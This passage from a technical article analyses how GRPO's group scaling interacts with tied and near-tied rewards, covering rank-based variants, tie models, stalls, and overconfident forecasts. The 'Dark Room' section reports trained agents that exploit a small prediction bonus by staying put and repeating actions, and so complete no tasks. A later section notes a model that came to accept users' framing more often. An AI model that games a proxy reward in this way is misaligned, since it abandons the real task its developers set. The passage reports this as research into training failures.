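Some software pools the steps from all attempts at a task, so an unusual step in an otherwise uniform pool can receive a much larger advantage than the number of attempts suggests. Wang's agents made four attempts at each task, with up to 50 steps per attempt, and the program computed one mean and one standard deviation over as many as 200 step rewards. With the sample standard deviation, the largest possible advantage is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. The advantages of 7 to 9 in Wang's runs would have been impossible if the program had compared only the four attempts.

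### What group scaling optimizes

Group scaling also changes how much each prompt counts. Let p be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly, and let S₊ and S₋ be the average gradients over all the correct and all the incorrect answers it could give. Since the average gradient over all possible answers is zero, p × S₊ + (1 − p) × S₋ = 0. The gradient of p is p × S₊, and substituting from this equation gives

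∇p = p × (1 − p) × (S₊ − S₋)

In a very large group, k/G is close to p, so σ² is close to p × (1 − p). Without group scaling, the update is therefore ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With it, the update is ∇p / sqrt(p × (1 − p)), which is the gradient of

2 × arcsin(sqrt(p))

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) both derive this objective. Like the plain success rate, it rises with p to a maximum at p = 1, but it is steeper near 0 and 1. Statisticians have long used the same function to make the noise in an estimated proportion roughly independent of the proportion.

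The arcsine formula greatly overstates the effect for groups of ordinary size. The table gives the factor by which the average update multiplies ∇p, counting tied groups as zero:

| Chance of success | No group scaling, G = 8 | Group scaling, G = 8 | Group scaling, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.88 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.88 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
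| 1% or 99% | 0.88 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

In very large groups, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, but in groups of eight it gets only 1.4 times the weight. For groups of size G, the weight cannot exceed sqrt(G − 1), because for very hard prompts almost every mixed group has just one correct answer. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives weights of 3.16 at 5% and 1.87 at 50% for groups of sixteen, a ratio of 1.7.

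Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates. In the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total update without group scaling and 24.7% with it. In their simulation with groups of eight, scaling raised that share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, were the first to describe this reweighting as a fault in GRPO. They call it a "question-level difficulty bias", and their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the group's standard deviation. If the goal is the highest average success rate, they are right that this division points the update in a different direction from the gradient of that average. Changing the learning rate can't correct this, because it multiplies every prompt's contribution by the same number.

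Dr. GRPO multiplies the contrast between right and wrong answers by p × (1 − p), a factor that is part of the gradient of the success rate itself. *DisCO* (2025) objects that this means Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias, but the factor is a bias only if the goal is to give the contrast equal weight on every prompt.

Others see the extra weight as useful. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interpret the standard deviation as a measure of how sharply the objective curves for a given prompt. Dividing by it then works like an adaptive step size, which they prove speeds up convergence under certain conditions. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the initially hardest quarter of prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with group scaling and 88% without it. In this simplified setting, progress on one prompt couldn't affect another. Group scaling also at least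 doubles every advantage when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so at an equal learning rate some of the gain would come from larger steps.

Experiments with language models have found smaller differences. Ge and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the scaling methods on a seven-billion-parameter model. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained models to recommend films, rewarding them for titles that Reddit users had suggested. Their two-billion-parameter model found 0.69 percentage points more of those titles when they divided by each group's standard deviation than when they divided by the whole batch's. The choice made no clear difference for larger models. Davis and Recht see no theoretical reason to prefer the arcsine objective to the plain success rate, and point out that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum with either.

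So the choice matters fairly little for right-or-wrong rewards at common group sizes. It can matter more for graded rewards, because their standard deviation may reflect something other than difficulty. In *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan vehicle movements, groups with unsafe plans had more widely spread rewards than groups with only safe ones, so group scaling gave less weight to the situations in which safety was at stake.

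### Whether ties bias the update

Ties don't bias training against very hard or very easy prompts, even though a tied group produces no update, as long as GRPO subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Consider a prompt with a 5% success rate and groups of eight. About 66% of its groups tie and contribute nothing. In the other 34%, the multiplier σ² averages 0.123, while the true gradient's multiplier is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The mixed groups' updates are therefore 2.6 times too large on average. Since only 34% of groups are mixed, the average update over all groups is 0.875, or 7/8, of the true gradient, the same fraction as for any other success rate.

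The result is (G − 1)/G for every success rate, so the column without group scaling in the last table is constant. This is the same harmless factor that comes from including an answer's own reward in the group mean. Ties still make the updates noisier, because for this prompt two-thirds of groups contribute nothing and the rest overshoot.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in mixed groups, the mean-centred advantages of answers are too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. This is compatible with the claim above because the result applies only to mixed groups. The paper also states that the average error is zero when tied groups are included.

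They conclude that GRPO gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts. In the example above, a correct answer should have a mean-centred advantage of 0.95, but in mixed groups it gets 0.83 on average. Since 0.83 is 7/8 of 0.95, the shortfall comes almost entirely from the constant factor that applies to every prompt. Ties contribute little, because a group that contains a correct answer can tie only if all eight answers are correct. The advantages of incorrect answers are distorted more, at −0.145 in mixed groups instead of −0.05, but the zeros that incorrect answers receive in tied groups offset this.

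Resampling the same prompt until it produced a mixed group would upset the balance. Even without group scaling, the prompt with a 5% success rate would then get 2.6 times its true gradient, about three times the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate.

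## What the statistics of tied rankings add

Subtracting the group's mean from an answer's reward is the same as comparing the answer with every member of the group and averaging the differences:

r_i − mean = (1/G) × the sum over j of (r_i − r_j)

When two answers have the same reward, their difference is zero, so the comparison adds nothing to either advantage. The whole update splits up in the same way. If s_i is the gradient of answer i's log-probability, then without group scaling

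update = (1/G²) × the sum over all pairs of (r_i − r_j) × (s_i − s_j)

where each pair counts once. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a sum of this kind, with G × (G − 1) in place of G², to show that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, which here means an average over all the pairs in a sample.

A group of eight answers has 28 pairs. With right-or-wrong rewards, 16 of those pairs have different rewards if four answers are correct, but only 7 do if one answer is correct. Group scaling multiplies every pair's contribution by the same number, so it can enlarge the contributions of untied pairs, but a tied pair's contribution stays at zero. Some newer training methods replace rewards with ranks, and statisticians worked out long ago how ties affect ranks.

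### Mid-ranks and the tie correction

Ranking sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and replaces each one with its position. Tied answers each get the average of their positions, called the mid-rank. In a group with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, the five answers with 0 occupy positions 1 to 5, so each gets a mid-rank of 3. The two answers with 0.1 share positions 6 and 7 and each get 6.5, and the best answer gets 8.

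Mid-ranks also reflect pairwise comparisons. An answer's mid-rank minus the average rank equals half the difference between the number of answers it beats and the number that beat it. The answers with reward 0.1 beat five others and lose to one, so their mid-rank is 2 above the average of 4.5. Ranking therefore keeps the sign of each difference r_i − r_j but discards its size, and a tied pair still adds nothing.

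Ties make the ranks less spread out. Without ties, the ranks 1 to G have a variance of (G² − 1)/12. Giving t tied answers the same mid-rank removes the variation within that block, which multiplies the variance by

C = 1 − [the sum over tied blocks of (t³ − t)] / (G³ − G)

Statisticians call C the tie correction. It is 1 when no answers tie and 0 when the whole group ties. In the example, the tied blocks of five and two answers give C = 1 − (120 + 6)/504 = 0.75.

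Right-or-wrong rewards produce two blocks, k correct answers and G − k incorrect ones, and the formula simplifies to

C = 3k × (G − k) / (G² − 1)

The variance of the rewards is σ² = k × (G − k)/G², so C is σ² multiplied by 3G²/(G² − 1). This multiplier is the same for every group of a given size, so C adds no information to the standard deviation that GRPO already computes. For groups of eight, C is 0.76 with four correct answers and 0.33 with one.

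Replacing right-or-wrong rewards with mid-ranks doesn't change the GRPO advantages. The mid-rank of the correct answers is always exactly G/2 above that of the incorrect ones, however many there are of each. The mid-ranks are therefore the original rewards multiplied by G/2, plus a constant, and standardizing them within the group gives the ordinary GRPO advantages, including zeros when all the answers tie.

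### What ranks do to partial credit

With three or more reward levels, ranking does change the advantages. In the group with five 0s, two 0.1s and one 1, ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −0.46, −0.15 and +2.62. Standardized mid-ranks give −0.76, +1.01 and +1.76.

The successful answer now dominates the update less, but the two answers that scored 0.1 go from being mildly discouraged to strongly encouraged. Together, they now have more positive weight than the success (2.02 against 1.76). This helps if 0.1 marks real progress towards a solution. But if a verifier gives 0.1 merely for an expression it can parse, the update pushes the model more strongly towards valid syntax than towards correct answers. Ranks would also treat a partial score of 0.99 the same as 0.1.

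Using ranks also doesn't prevent small reward differences from being inflated in a nearly tied group. If seven answers score 1 and one scores 0.99, the ranks take only two values, and the lower answer still gets an advantage of −2.65 after standardizing.

### Breaking ties

Software can also break ties by ordering the tied answers instead of assigning mid-ranks. If the order is random, each tied answer's rank equals its mid-rank on average, with variance (t² − 1)/12 in a block of t answers. Standardizing then divides by the standard deviation of untied ranks, which is larger than that of mid-ranks, so each answer's average advantage is sqrt(C) times its advantage under mid-ranks.

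The noise matters most in a fully tied group. Mid-ranks give all eight responses an advantage of zero, while breaking the ties at random and standardizing the ranks gives advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. The average update is still zero, but each update has advantages of ordinary size and is entirely noise.

Breaking ties by an arbitrary fixed order, such as the answers' positions in the computer's memory, works like breaking them at random if the order is unrelated to the answers' content. Otherwise it can create a false preference. If the software lists answers as they finish, for instance, short answers tend to come first, and breaking ties by list position rewards or punishes brevity. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, points out that GRPO depends on the correct order within a group and that a reversed pair pushes the model in the wrong direction. Nigam, Springael and Sörensen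 (2026), in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings*, raise a similar concern about rankings of people, where arbitrary tie-breaking can favour one demographic group. Their measure of distance between rankings gives a pair tied in only one ranking the same penalty as a reversed pair. In GRPO, however, a tie is less harmful than a reversal, because a tie only leaves out a comparison.

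The order of tied answers doesn't matter when a method uses it only to look up reward values. *OrderGrad* (2026), which optimizes statistics of the sorted rewards instead of their mean, orders ties by position in the batch. Swapping two equal rewards changes neither the sorted list nor the expected values. The order does matter when each position has its own advantage, or when tied items differ in some other quantity that affects the result. Brauer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights*, call the handling of ties "surprisingly sensitive" in a score that insurers use to check how well a model ranks customers by risk. Customers with the same predicted risk can have different claims, so their order can affect which model looks better.

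### Training on ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replaced GRPO's advantages with equally spaced ranks. The best answer gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest lie at equal intervals between them:

A_i = 2 − 4 × (position − 1)/(G − 1)

Position 1 is the best answer. The reason given is that reward models usually learn from human choices between two answers, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

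The formula needs a strict order, and the method has no rule for ties. In a fully tied group, one answer would still get +2 and another −2. The experiments hardly tested this, because they used learned reward models, whose finely graded scores rarely tie exactly. Near-ties would have been more common. The method amplifies unreliable differences as much as the "even small but reliable ordinal differences" that Choi and colleagues say it amplifies. In a group of eight, answers next to each other in the ranking are always 0.57 apart, even if only noise separates their scores.

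They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to chat, with GPT-5 as the judge. At matching training steps, the 8-billion-parameter model won 52% to 61% of summary comparisons against its GRPO-trained counterpart and 46% to 59% of chat comparisons. The 4-billion-parameter model's advantage in summaries had mostly disappeared by the end of training, when it won 49% to 54% of comparisons.

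GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. Some of this speedup may come from larger updates. Both methods used the same learning rate, but GOPO's average squared advantage is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), which is 1.71 for the groups of eight used in training, compared with 1 in GRPO.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, did use mid-ranks. Their method, T2-GRPO, trains a model to talk with people who have dementia, using a second model to simulate the patient. After each turn, software rates the patient's distress and resistance from 0 to 3, and the caregiver model earns a reward for any decrease. Many turns change neither rating, so many rewards tie at zero. The method converts the mid-ranks into centred ranks between −1 and +1:

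centred rank = 2 × (mid-rank − 1)/(G − 1) − 1

An answer's rank-based advantage equals the number of answers in its group that it beats minus the number that beat it, divided by G − 1, where G is the group size. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is exactly the answer's reward minus the average reward of the other answers, so using it amounts to omitting the division by the group's standard deviation.

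Song and colleagues chose centred ranks because, under standardization, one positive result among many zeros gives all the zeros a negative advantage. Centred ranks shrink this penalty but don't remove it. With one success and seven zeros, each zero's advantage goes from −0.38 to −0.14, while the success's goes from +2.65 to +1. The penalty for each zero is still one-seventh the size of the success's advantage, as it must be whenever the advantages sum to zero and tied answers get the same advantage.

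The table shows how the different methods treat the earlier three-level group:

| Reward | Answers | GRPO | Standardized mid-ranks | T2-GRPO's centred ranks | GOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.46 | −0.76 | −0.43 | −2.00 to +0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.15 | +1.01 | +0.57 | +0.86 and +1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | +2.62 | +1.76 | +1.00 | +2.00 |

With GOPO's strict order, one of the five equally bad answers becomes more likely and another gets the largest possible penalty.

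In Song and colleagues' tests, replacing standardization with centred ranks raised the caregiving score from 0.74 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was 0.04 in each of three other comparisons, which added turn-by-turn feedback, a safety rule or both. Song and colleagues attribute the improvement to ties in the turn rewards. However, the gain was nearly as large without turn-by-turn feedback, so those ties probably don't explain all of it. Centred ranks also limit the size of the advantages, which could help by itself.

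### Comparing intervals instead of scores

A score can come with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, gave each answer an interval of plausible rewards. They first measured how far a scorer's predictions were from the true rewards on a small set of labelled answers. They then made the intervals wide enough to contain the true reward about 90% of the time. If c_i is the midpoint of answer i's interval and h_i is half its width, the advantage is

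A_i = (1/G) × the sum over j of w_ij × (c_i − c_j), with w_ij = λ/(h_i + h_j + λ)

The constant λ, set to 1 in the main experiments, controls how quickly uncertainty reduces a comparison's weight. If all the intervals have zero width, every weight is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary centred reward. Unlike ranking, the method keeps small differences small, and wide intervals shrink them further. Two answers with the same midpoint still add nothing to each other's advantage, so a group whose midpoints are all equal remains tied.

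The weights can change the sign of an advantage. In one of Lee and colleagues' training groups, one wrong answer had a midpoint of 0.06, six correct answers tied at 0.85, and a seventh correct answer had 0.74 with a wider interval. The seventh answer was just below the average of the midpoints, so ordinary centring would have given it an advantage of about −0.002. The intervals gave less weight to its comparisons with the six tied answers than to its comparison with the wrong answer, which raised its advantage to about +0.003. This change was tiny compared with the wrong answer's advantage of −0.68 under ordinary centring.

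On a synthetic selection task with three runs per method, Range-GRPO reached 39.4% accuracy. Ordinary centring on the midpoints reached 31.8%, but its standard deviation across runs was 14 points, so the difference is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics questions and 1,024 unlabelled questions from other subjects. It averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on others, compared with 40.6% and 52.9% for the best competing method that used the same mix of labels. That method also obtained its rewards differently, so the benchmark results don't isolate the effect of the pairwise weights.

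### Giving ties their own probability

When a judge compares answers two at a time, a statistical model can turn the results into scores. The standard model, Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a positive strength λ and sets the probability that answer i beats answer j to λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). It doesn't allow for ties, but two older extensions do. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses both extensions to rank language models by their right-or-wrong results.

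Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, has a tie parameter ν of at least 1:

P(i beats j) = λ_i / (λ_i + νλ_j)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × λ_i × λ_j / [(λ_i + νλ_j) × (νλ_i + λ_j)]

Davidson's model, from 1970, has a tie parameter δ of at least 0:

P(i beats j) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j + δ × sqrt(λ_i × λ_j))

P(tie) = δ × sqrt(λ_i × λ_j) / (λ_i + λ_j + δ × sqrt(λ_i × λ_j))

With ν = 1 in Rao and Kupper's model or δ = 0 in Davidson's, ties disappear and both models reduce to Bradley–Terry. With ν = 3 or δ = 2, evenly matched answers tie half the time. At those settings, an answer four times as strong as its opponent wins 57% of the time, loses 8% and ties 35% under Rao and Kupper's model. Under Davidson's, it wins 44% of the time, loses 11% and ties 44%.

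The difference comes from the reasoning behind the models. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces that reasoning. Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. Davidson wanted the odds of winning against losing to equal the ratio of strengths, here four to one, whether or not ties are possible. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's model to ties among more than two items.

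These models can learn from a tie, whereas GRPO ignores a tied pair. Chen, Yang and colleagues added the models to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Labelling a pair as a tie pulls the two answers' implied rewards together. Adding nearly equal pairs to the training data, with one answer still labelled as the winner, made ordinary DPO worse at translation and summarization. The tie-aware versions, trained with those pairs labelled as ties, avoided that decline and kept the model closer to its starting point.

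Neither model can recover differences that are missing from the verifier's output. If the comparisons come from right-or-wrong rewards, all correct answers have identical records and therefore equal strengths. A judge that compares the answers' content can provide more information.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used such a judge to train a small Gemma-4 model to argue about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had the model argue each one from five ethical viewpoints. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and then judged all 28 pairs itself, in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if the model's preference changed with the order. They used Rao and Kupper's model to convert the results into strengths. Each argument's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven, without group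 scaling.

The reward also included a length penalty, equal to 0.3 times the number of standard deviations by which an argument exceeded its group's average length. If all eight arguments tied on strength, the penalty alone would determine the update. Inflation could then make a difference of a few words count as much as a difference of several hundred.

After training, the model was more consistent but not a better moral judge. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 6.6% of ambiguous dilemmas, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted users' framing of a problem more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not run a version without the tie model, so these results don't show whether the tie model helped.

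### Equal quality or a blunt instrument

Two answers can tie because they are equally good or because the scorer can't detect the difference. If they are equally good, a zero contribution is correct and breaking the tie only adds noise. If the scorer is too coarse, telling the answers apart requires a finer measurement, which neither ranks nor tie probabilities can supply. For example, eight correct final answers to an arithmetic problem are equally good for most purposes, but eight failed proofs probably differ in quality.

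Neither the tie rate alone nor a fitted tie parameter can distinguish the two cases. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that a single tie parameter did not describe all pairs of chatbots well, so how often two competitors tie depends on more than the difference in their strengths.

An independent measure of quality can help show whether ties come from equal quality or from the judge's limitations. If they come from equal quality, they should become rare as the quality gap grows. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested this on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Their small judge changed its preference with the order of the arguments in 35% of pairs when the human ratings were close and in 23% when they were far apart, so many of its ties came from its own limitations. A larger judge with 31 billion parameters went from 17% to 3%, which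 is much closer to what equal quality would produce. When the ratings were close, even the consistent preferences matched the human ones only 55% of the time for the small judge and 57% for the large one, so a strict ranking of such answers would consist largely of guesses.

Kendall's tau-b measures how well two rankings agree when either contains ties:

tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / sqrt(U₁ × U₂)

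U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of untied pairs in the two rankings. Tau-b runs from −1 for complete disagreement to +1 for complete agreement. On a set of expert-rated arguments, the larger judge's tau-b with each of three experts was between 0.45 and 0.47, within the experts' range of 0.43 to 0.55 with each other.

A coarse scorer can have a low tau-b even if it never reverses a pair. Suppose people rank eight answers from best to worst without ties, and a right-or-wrong verifier never places a worse answer above a better one. Its tau-b is 16/sqrt(16 × 28) = 0.76 if it marks four answers correct and 0.5 if it marks only one correct. Developers should therefore also count reversed pairs. If the verifier ties all eight answers, tau-b is zero divided by zero, as is the GRPO advantage without epsilon in its denominator.

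A scorer can also get worse at telling answers apart during training. The small judge shared its weights with the model in training, so it changed too. It gave no consistent preference on 33.5% of the human-rated pairs before training and 47.3% afterwards. The pairs were the same, so the increase must have come from the judge. On pairs that it resolved both times, its agreement with people hardly changed (82.4% before and 82.2% after), so measuring accuracy on those pairs would have missed the problem. Re-scoring a fixed set of answers at intervals during training would reveal it.

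## When training stalls or collapses

Ties and near-ties can make training fail in two ways. In a stall, the answers within most groups tie, so the updates shrink and the model stops improving. In a collapse, the answers in many groups tie on the task but differ in a minor score, such as a bonus for tidy formatting. Group scaling enlarges those small differences into full-strength updates, and the model gets better at the minor score while its success at the task falls. Either failure can end with task success low and flat, so a graph of task success alone doesn't show which one has occurred.

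### How a run stalls

In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. They compared the advantages at the start of training with those after 240 steps. As accuracy rose, most advantages moved close to zero, while the few remaining wrong answers received large negative ones.

The table shows how this happens for a prompt that the model answers correctly 95% of the time, with groups of eight:

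| Wrong answers in the group | Share of groups | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 28% | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 2 | 5% | +0.58 | −1.73 |

About two-thirds of all answers get an advantage of exactly zero, and another quarter get +0.38. Only 3.5% get −2.65, too few to keep the updates large. Averaged over all groups, the multiplier on the difference between correct and incorrect answers' gradients is 0.12, compared with 0.46 for a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the group's accuracy approaches 100%. In a group of eight, it can't exceed 2.65, because that is the penalty when only one answer is wrong, and when none are wrong the rewards tie.

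This kind of stall may only mean that the model has mastered its training prompts. Stalls on hard prompts are a bigger problem. Zhou and colleagues found that the model improved quickly on easy questions, which then stopped producing updates, but improved slowly on hard ones and left many unsolved, because it rarely sampled a correct answer to reinforce.

Wang recorded an extreme case in HiddenRule-Gym, a simulated set of rooms and devices whose rules the agent must work out. After training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 10.7% of test games, little better than the 7.7% achieved by random valid actions. Almost every attempt failed, and the gradient norm was only about 0.05, compared with about 1.0 for a four-billion-parameter model. In checks during training, the smaller model succeeded 8.3% of the time and the larger one 26.6%.

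### What still moves a stalled model

If a run uses a KL penalty, only that penalty affects the update from a tied group. Hu and colleagues point out that it pulls the model back towards the reference model. When most groups tie, this pull could gradually undo earlier learning.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance in language-model agents. They sorted prompts into six bins by how much rewards varied among attempts at the same prompt, then measured the gradient from the rewards separately from the gradient from regularization (the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output). The reward gradient grew with reward variance, while the regularization gradient was about the same in every bin. Wang and colleagues count regularization as noise, along with sampling luck, because it doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. By that definition, noise makes up a larger share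 of the update when reward variance is lower.

They link low reward variance to "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning varies in wording but hardly depends on the prompt. This is closer to a stall than a collapse, since the proposed cause is a weak reward gradient. To detect it, they calculate the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. If the reasoning is no more likely under its own prompt than under the others, the model is probably using a template. Across runs, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with task success. Measures of entropy, which track how varied the output is, had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so someone monitoring only entropy would have missed the problem.

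Wang and colleagues ran a further test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They ranked the prompts by reward variance at every step and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the ranking. The models trained on the two quarters with the highest variance reached 21.1% and 19.5% success, and the other two reached 10.7% and 11.0%. The models learned less from low-variance prompts, but the test doesn't show that regularization was the reason.

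The proof in *RAGEN-2* that low variance limits the reward gradient also has a gap for GRPO, because it uses advantages without group scaling. With group scaling, advantages shrink only when rewards are exactly tied or their differences are close to epsilon. If the remaining differences in a nearly tied group are random, the model gets a full-sized update of noise. If they come from a score the model can learn to raise, the updates keep pushing it in one direction.

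### The Dark Room experiments

Wang's study of this second case is named after a philosophical puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise doesn't just stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. The study consists of 74 training runs, a few of which were unfinished when the paper appeared. Wang registered predictions before the runs they concerned had finished.

Most of the runs used ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted a few facts about what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program checked them. The bonus was the change in the prediction score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient. Over an attempt, these changes add up to the last score minus the first, so with a coefficient of 0.1 the total bonus could not exceed 0.1. The reward for completing the task was 10.

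This limit gave no protection, because the software standardized the rewards of individual steps instead of the totals. In groups where every attempt failed, only the bonus and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions varied, and group scaling cancelled the bonus's coefficient. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the success rate late in training was 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0%, compared with 49.5% without the bonus.

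All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and ordinary group scaling throughout collapsed, not counting those in HiddenRule-Gym, where success was too low to fall. The eleven runs included models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, groups of 4, 8 and 16, and a second environment, WebShop, in which agents buy products on a simulated website. Larger groups did not reliably delay collapse. Success reached zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen.

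The four-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34% by training step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. At all three model sizes, the agents ended up predicting their next observation with an accuracy of 1.0, using all 50 permitted steps and completing no tasks. Wang replayed one collapsed agent beside a healthy one of the same size. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so it would have scored better than the healthy agent on a formatting check.

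The collapse was self-reinforcing. As the agent favoured predictable situations, it completed fewer tasks, so more groups contained only failures and the bonus determined more of the update. In the run with groups of eight, the share of all-fail groups rose from 50–60% to 100% around when the success rate reached zero. In healthy runs, the share fell to about 25%.

Wang then removed one ingredient at a time. The table gives success in the last six checks during training, which used 32 games each, and in a final test of 140 games:

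| Bonus | Advantage calculation | Late in training | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Group scaling | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | Group scaling | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | Group mean subtracted, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No | Group mean subtracted, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Yes | Group scaling, all-fail groups skipped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to about the level of the run without the bonus. The bonus itself therefore brought no measurable gain.

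Skipping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but Wang calls this a partial rescue because success late in training was ten points below the baseline. Skipping discarded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, and the bonus could still affect groups with both successes and failures. In the larger final test, the gap was about two points, well within the margin of error, so the recovery may have been nearly complete.

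Other tests point to the same cause. GiGPO, a variant that also compares individual steps but still divides by a group's standard deviation, collapsed. Three other methods did not collapse: PPO, which uses a value model; a method that subtracts the average of the other rewards without dividing; and a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The last of these reached 48.4% success, against 55.2% without the bonus. The problem therefore seems to be dividing by the group's own standard deviation, not standardizing rewards in general. Most of these tests were single runs on one family of models, so the difference between collapsing and not collapsing is more reliable than the exact percentages.

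Removing the division after the collapse did not help. Wang tried this on an agent that had reached zero success 70 steps earlier, and the agent completed no tasks in any check over the next 50 steps of training. The change removed the enlarged advantages, but every attempt still failed, so the task reward gave the model nothing to learn from. Gradually reducing the coefficient to zero prevented the collapse only if the reduction finished during the early period of improvement.

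### What a collapse requires

First, the bonus has to account for most of the reward differences within a group. This is clearest in all-fail groups. WebShop gives partial scores, so its groups didn't tie exactly at zero, yet the bonus still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% on a small catalogue of products and from 29.2% to 0.5% on a large one. Wang attributes this to task scores within a group often being close together. Leaving out the division restored success on the small catalogue to 59.4%.

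In ALFWorld, the bonus is a more likely cause of the collapse than the penalty for invalid actions, because runs with the penalty and no bonus didn't collapse. The coefficient sweep can't separate the two explanations, because changing the bonus coefficient would make no difference if either one dominated the reward differences.

For training to collapse, the model also has to be able to exploit the score. Wang predicted a collapse after replacing the prediction scores with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Success fell to 23.4%, but the run never became stuck at zero. Random rewards add noise to the updates but don't consistently favour any behaviour the model could learn.

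An exploitable score is less dangerous if all responses soon get about the same score. In one run, the agent received a bonus for saying it was confident. It quickly learned to say so every time, so the bonus became nearly constant. The run didn't collapse, but its final test score was 38.6%, compared with an average of 44.1% for the three baseline runs.

Lasting differences in an exploitable score don't always cause a collapse. A bonus for improvements in prediction accuracy met both conditions, but the agent still completed 32.1% of tasks in the final test. Wang suggests that a complete collapse may also require a simple behaviour that maximizes the bonus without progress on the task, such as repeating one action in a predictable place.

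### Forecasts that become too confident

Group scaling can also damage a model without reducing its accuracy. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search dated news articles and give probabilities for future events. One reward was the negative Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, counting what happened as 1 and everything else as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster gets the best average score by giving honest probabilities.

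Group scaling breaks this incentive, because all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the forecasts in a group lie close together near 80%. If the event happens, the higher forecasts score slightly better and training pushes the probability up; otherwise, training pushes it down. Without group scaling, each downward push is four times as strong, because the forecasts were further from the outcome, but upward pushes happen four times as often, so the two balance at 80%. Group scaling makes the pushes equally strong, so the more frequent upward pushes make the forecasts drift towards 100%.

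Ye and colleagues show that, for events with several possible outcomes, scaling in a large group divides each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the scores that the forecasts would receive if that outcome occurred. The update favours the resulting probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. These match the true probabilities only if the standard deviation is the same for every outcome. Depending on the standard deviations, scaling can make forecasts more confident, less confident or simply wrong.

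To test this, they trained two pairs of models, one on the Brier score and the other on a logarithmic score. The models in each pair differed only in whether they used group scaling. In both pairs, group scaling made the probabilities progressively worse by both measures, while the accuracy of the most likely outcome stayed about the same. The forecasts became overconfident, with events happening less often than the stated probabilities implied. The models still separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones about as well, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

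### When group scaling does no harm

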